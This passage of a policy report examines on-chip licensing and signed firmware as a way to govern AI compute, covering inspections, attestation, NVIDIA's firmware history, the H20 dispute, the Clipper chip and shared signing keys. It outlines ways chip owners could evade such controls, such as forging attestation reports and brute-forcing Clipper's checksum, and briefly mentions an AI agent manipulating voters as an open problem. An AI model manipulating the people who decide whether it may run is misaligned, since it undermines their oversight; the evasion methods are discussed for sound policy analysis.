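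Unlocking a large cluster is therefore hard to hide, provided the inspector has a complete list of chips and can recognise an altered one. The second condition is harder to meet because, although a cut seal is visible, a software attack may disappear as soon as the owner restarts the chip, so the inspector has to arrive without warning. If the inspector recognised only half of the altered chips examined, they would catch an owner with 500 altered chips 78% of the time with the 60-chip sample, instead of 95%.

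Inspections also take staff. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends reserving on-site visits for high-risk exports because these visits are effective but expensive. Video tours directed by an auditor cost less, but an owner could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. Avellar suggests using location checks, which time a chip's replies to trusted servers, to decide where to send inspectors. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has outdated technology and a small budget. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar expects that this would not be enough. Accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

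Attestation can cover the time between visits, since a chip can send a signed report every day. But an owner who can forge the reports can defeat it, and equipment for attacking the reports of server processors keeps getting easier to obtain. The Hacker News (2026) reported on an attack called DDRop, which defeats protections in Intel and AMD servers using a device that costs under $200 to build. These servers encrypt their memory but don't check that the data they read back is the latest version. An inspector can limit the damage by comparing the reports with the physical chips, for example by choosing a chip on site and having it sign a new random number.

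Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the data center's network cables instead of its chips. A device on every cable to the outside would record a hash of all the data passing through it, and the operator would keep the data itself. An auditor could later pick any hash and have the operator send the matching data to a separate, secure facility. Staff there would rerun the declared work and check that it produces the same data. Optical splitters, which passively divide the light in a fibre, would let both sides confirm that only the hashes reach the auditor.

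This method would work even if the owner had unlocked every chip, because the results of secret computing would still have to leave through a monitored cable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device, which they have not yet built, would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. The method doesn't stop secret computing inside the building, and guards must keep anyone from carrying results out on a disk or adding an unmonitored cable.

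All of these checks require the owner's cooperation. If a government expels the inspectors, the regulator learns that something is wrong and can stop issuing licences, which shuts down the chips that are still locked. But if the government has already prepared an attack, the regulator has only until the government finishes applying it to the remaining chips. Applying it could take a year if technicians must spend four hours on each of 10,000 chips, or an afternoon if the attack is a file they can copy to every chip.

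## Who controls a chip that runs only signed firmware?

A regulator that can stop a treaty-breaker's chips by withholding licences can stop an honest company's chips the same way. Whoever holds the firmware signing key has even more power, because they can change the rule in the next update. A company that spends $300 million on 10,000 GPUs can sell, rent out or scrap them, but the key holder must approve any firmware their controllers run.

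NVIDIA's GPUs already require signed firmware, though they enforce no compute rule. This requirement has hindered the developers of one open-source driver since 2014.

### Nouveau and the firmware nobody else could sign

Nouveau is a free Linux driver for NVIDIA's GPUs. Its developers used to write their own firmware for the small controllers inside the GPU, but that changed with the Maxwell generation. In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, Ritger (2014) told them on NVIDIA's behalf that some functions of the chip would now require firmware signed by NVIDIA. Ritger described the restricted set as small but expected it to grow.

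The signing requirement soon covered 3D graphics. According to Phoronix's *That Was Fast*, the developers of Nouveau, the open-source driver for Nvidia cards, waited "the better part of two years" for signed firmware for the GeForce GTX 900 cards. The lead developer had 3D games running within a day of the firmware's release, so the missing signature was probably the main obstacle.

For Pascal, the next generation, NVIDIA released most of the graphics firmware a year after launch (Nouveau, 2017). The power-management firmware was still missing, and without it nouveau couldn't control the fans or raise the card's clock speeds from the low setting at which it starts. Owners who chose the open driver therefore got much slower performance than those who used NVIDIA's.

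The situation improved after NVIDIA added the GSP to its GPUs, starting with the Turing generation of 2018. In 2022 NVIDIA published the source code of its own kernel driver for Turing and later cards. Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022) called the release "a mixed bag". NVIDIA had by then moved much of the driver's work into the GSP's firmware, and it let Linux distributors ship that firmware. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, told a 2023 conference that this let Nouveau run these GPUs at full speed, according to the Linux news site LWN.

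NVIDIA had given the developers signed firmware but not the ability to sign their own. Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7* noted that the open driver now needed more closed code than before, and that NVIDIA doesn't keep the firmware's interface stable between releases. Owners of many older cards gained nothing, and the developers write in Nouveau's *Accelerated Open Source driver for NVIDIA GPUs* that they see "little hope" of reclocking Pascal, Volta and the later Maxwell chips.

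These cards ran slowly without NVIDIA switching anything off, because it did not release a file that nobody else could supply. Under a licensing scheme, the effect would be harsher if a regulator did not issue a license, because the chip would stop instead of running slowly.

### What a local rule reveals

A rule that the chip enforces itself can protect privacy better than usage reporting. Petrie's firmware licence counts clock cycles, so nobody outside has to learn which model the owner trained or on what data.

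The regulator still learns something about how chips are used from the requests. If a chip uses 50 of Petrie's 5.8-day licences in a year, the regulator knows it ran for at most about 290 days. Requests from a whole cluster show roughly how big it is and when the owner expanded it. Attestation adds each chip's permanent identity and its firmware version, so anyone who collects the reports for several years could follow a chip from one owner to the next. Export officials want to track chips this way, but a cloud company might not want its competitors to have the same records.

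Some rules would require the firmware to examine the chip's work. For example, a cycle count isn't enough to enforce a rule that permits running AI models but forbids large training runs, because it doesn't show which kind of work the chip is doing.

The firmware, GSP-RM, is a bigger privacy problem than the licence requests. It has privileged control of the GPU's resources, and the owner can neither read its source code nor replace it. The owner therefore can't rule out that it copies a customer's data or a model's parameters. Attestation doesn't help, because it shows only that the chip is running the file NVIDIA signed, not what that file does. Monitoring the server's network traffic would expose crude spying but could miss a rare, well-disguised transmission.

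### China's questions about the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market within American export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks".

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also cited American lawmakers' plans to require tracking on exported chips. It published no evidence that the H20 could be tracked or disabled remotely.

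The legal threat was small too. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explained that a summons is not usually a penalty, and that company fines under the relevant laws would reach only 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. Losing customers would cost far more. In March 2023, the same regulator opened a formal security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Micron failed the review within two months, which forced some operators of critical infrastructure to stop using its products.

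Beijing acted against the H20 without waiting for a review. By 12 August 2025, the authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the chip, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

NVIDIA denied the allegation at once and published a longer reply that month, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

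The denial may well be true, but Chinese buyers couldn't check it, because the firmware is closed. The denial also covers only the firmware that existed at the time. NVIDIA could sign an update that adds a shutdown function, and a new American law could require it to. A buyer could refuse the update, but would then miss the security fixes that came with it.

### The Clipper chip

NVIDIA's reply cited the Clipper chip as a warning. In April 1993, the US government announced Clipper, a chip designed by the National Security Agency to encrypt phone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy. Police with legal authority to tap a phone could ask for both halves.

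The chip sent a 128-bit field with every call, containing the key for that call, encrypted so that only the government could recover it. The receiving chip did not decrypt anything unless the field passed a 16-bit checksum.

That refusal was an on-chip rule, and it failed within about a year. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could feed a chip random fields until one passed, and so get strong encryption that the police couldn't open. One random field in 65,536 (2^16) passes, so at 38.5 milliseconds per attempt, the search takes 42 minutes on average.

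Blaze's attack on Clipper let users escape the government's control, as an AI chip's owner would try to do. It didn't let outsiders listen to anyone's calls, though NVIDIA says that Clipper's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the chip.

Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up the plan within a few years. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the episode also cost American companies business and helped European and Asian firms, which sold alternatives on the promise of privacy. It gives no figures for the losses.

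The Clipper chip is only partly comparable to chips that enforce compute rules. Clipper's keys could decrypt private conversations, whereas a licensing key can only allow or block computation. The manufacturer's firmware key is closer to Clipper's, because whoever holds it could add code that reads the owner's data.

### Ordinary security or remote control?

CNAS, which supports on-chip rules, also treats Clipper as a bad design. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), it gives the iPhone's Secure Enclave as a good example, crediting it with helping to deter theft by allowing only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. CNAS argues that a well-designed rule for AI chips needs neither secret monitoring nor a back door, and says some chip firms already sell licences that let them switch off certain features remotely.

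CNAS's stronger argument is that the alternatives are likely to be ever broader export bans or intrusive surveillance of AI users. It wants the US government to exempt chips with suitable security features from new export restrictions, and a foreign company might well prefer a locked chip to no chip.

NVIDIA rejects the comparison with phones, arguing that features such as "find my phone" and remote wipe are optional and under the user's control. That is fair for those two features, but an iPhone's owner can't turn off its firmware signature check, and neither can the owner of an H100. NVIDIA's distinction has also become harder to defend since November 2026, when it made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds abroad.

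The disagreement is more about what the signed code does than about signature checks. Most owners would choose a check that keeps out thieves and malware, but a licence check works against them, and they have no reason to accept one unless they can't get the chip without it.

Chip makers worry most about losing customers, which is a greater danger to them than the direct expense of location checks. CSIS estimates that the checks would cost a company like NVIDIA under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, while designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worry about American control through its software. CSIS expects that suppliers in Europe and Israel could benefit from similar worries about chips.

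NVIDIA also calls kill switches "a gift to hackers", but the danger is narrower with an offline licence. A thief who steals the regulator's key can unlock chips but can't lock them. To stop chips from running, an attacker has to prevent the regulator from issuing licences. If licences last 5.8 days and expire at evenly spread times, and owners hold no spares, a two-day outage at the regulator would stop about a third of the chips, and a six-day outage would stop all of them. Longer licences would make outages less harmful but give a dishonest owner more time to exploit a flaw.

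A foreign government has to wonder whether Washington would keep issuing licences during a trade dispute or a war. A current disagreement shows why that matters. Ukraine's president contends that limits on the Starshield satellite network are hampering the country's drone defences, while SpaceX, which runs the network, denies throttling it, according to Newsroom America. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) think American pressure on the company could speed up China's move to domestic chips. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in that message, but the notices about the H20 also suggest this. The rule does not cover buyers who switch to chips without an American lock.

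Civil-liberties groups argued against such locks long before anyone proposed them for AI chips. In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, objected that a website or software company could use the attestation features then coming to personal computers to refuse service to people who had changed their own software. He proposed an "owner override" that would let the owner make the computer report whatever software they chose. On an AI chip, this would make attestation useless to a regulator, because an altered chip could pass every check.

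Remote locking can serve a good cause. In 2022, Russian soldiers took nearly $5 million worth of farm machines from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some to Chechnya, where the machines were useless because someone had locked them remotely. The writer Cory Doctorow, a longtime critic of such locks, responded that anyone who hacked or pressured the company could lock farmers' machines anywhere.

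### Publishing the design

Publishing a chip's design addresses the fear of hidden functions. Bryankel writes that Caliptra's developers release the code, test cases and validation results for each version, and that independent firms use formal verification to check the design. Publication weakens the signature check very little, because the check depends on a secret key, not secret circuits. Attackers can study the boot ROM without extracting it first, but friendly reviewers can also find its mistakes before they become permanent.

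However, publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer who advises a start-up on a partly open security chip, warns on his blog, bunniestudios, that someone could swap a chip on its way to the customer. When he wrote, only chips made with older processes, of 90 to 180 nanometres, could be open down to the transistors, because manufacturers keep the details of newer processes confidential.

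For newer chips, Huang wants companies to publish at least the logic of the parts responsible for security. Analysts could then feed random data to a real chip and compare the results with a simulation. They could also speed up one block until it fails and check whether it fails at the speed the design predicts, since extra circuitry would slow some signals. These tests would make a backdoor harder to hide, though they couldn't rule one out.

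Huang also writes that secrecy makes sense when even a short delay to the enemy matters and the owner controls who gets the hardware, as with military equipment. AI chips meet only the first condition. A year's delay would cover at least a quarter of the time in which a chip is most useful for training, but secrecy is unlikely to last when possible attackers hold thousands of chips.

An open root of trust would leave the main firmware closed, and that firmware might contain the licence check. NVIDIA could publish the firmware's source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles it gets an identical file. Owners could then check what their chip was running by comparing the file's hash with the one in the chip's attestation report, though they still couldn't change the firmware.

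### A second signature from the owner

Letting owners veto firmware updates addresses the fear of an unwelcome one. Caliptra's own firmware already needs signatures from both the vendor and the owner, and Bryankel lists ownership transfer, for code that the owner endorses, among the new features of version 2.1. When a company sells its servers, the buyer must be able to take over the owner's signing role, or it would depend on the previous owner to approve updates.

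If firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the chip's owner, a government can't install a backdoor just by forcing the vendor to sign it. The compute rule stays in place, because the owner still can't load anything the vendor hasn't signed. But the owner can also refuse security fixes, which weakens enforcement whenever someone finds a flaw. If the regulator responds by renewing licences only for chips with the latest firmware, the owner's veto becomes weak, because refusing an update means losing the use of the chip.

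### Limits on what a licence can refuse

Firmware could restrict the regulator as well as the owner. When a licence runs out, the chip might slow down instead of stopping, or keep working for a grace period while the owner appeals. Either would address the fear of a sudden cut-off. A law could also restrict the regulator. CSIS notes that the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act barred features that disable a chip without due process. But a foreign buyer may not trust American courts to enforce it, whereas the firmware would apply the limit automatically.

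These guarantees weaken the lock because a dishonest owner gets them too. If unlicensed chips run at a tenth of their normal speed, 10,000 of them still do the work of 1,000 at full speed. A 60-day grace period would have covered 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training. A two-week grace period would be long enough to deal with an outage or hold an emergency hearing, but too short to complete a run of that length.

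The guarantee would also last only until the manufacturer signed firmware without it. An owner with a veto could reject that firmware, or designers could build the guarantee into the circuit. Ritger's notice about Maxwell suggests one way to do the latter, since Maxwell restricted only certain functions to signed firmware. An AI chip might let owners run their own code at low speed and require a licence for full speed, so that it would remain usable if the regulator disappeared.

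### Sharing the keys among states

If several governments shared the licensing key, a foreign buyer would no longer depend on Washington alone. Suppose *n* governments each hold a share and any *k* of them can sign a licence. Then *n* − *k* + 1 governments can block a licence by refusing to sign. With five governments and a threshold of three, licensing or blocking a chip takes three governments. Raising the threshold makes the key harder to steal but reduces the number of governments needed to cut off buyers. If the threshold is five, a thief needs all five shares, but any one government can shut down everyone's chips.

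The choice of members matters as much as the threshold. China would have little reason to trust a five-member committee that included three close American allies. A member that wanted to escape the rule would need to persuade only two others.

Governments need not be the only participants. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people an AI agent affects decide whether it may run, with the result issued as a signed compute licence. Supporters and objectors contribute units of a special currency. To limit the influence of wealth, the scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each (20 in total) count for (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 counts for 36. No vote can raise the computation above a fixed safety limit.

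Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm from this mathematical model, so it doesn't suit a treaty on the largest training runs. They also say that preventing the AI agent from manipulating the voters is an open problem.

Governments that share the licensing key would also have to share the firmware key. Otherwise the manufacturer, or a government that can give it orders, could still change the rule alone. Sharing the firmware key would give better protection against insiders and compelled signatures, but it would leave newly discovered flaws open for longer, because every urgent fix would have to wait until several governments had read the code and agreed to sign it.
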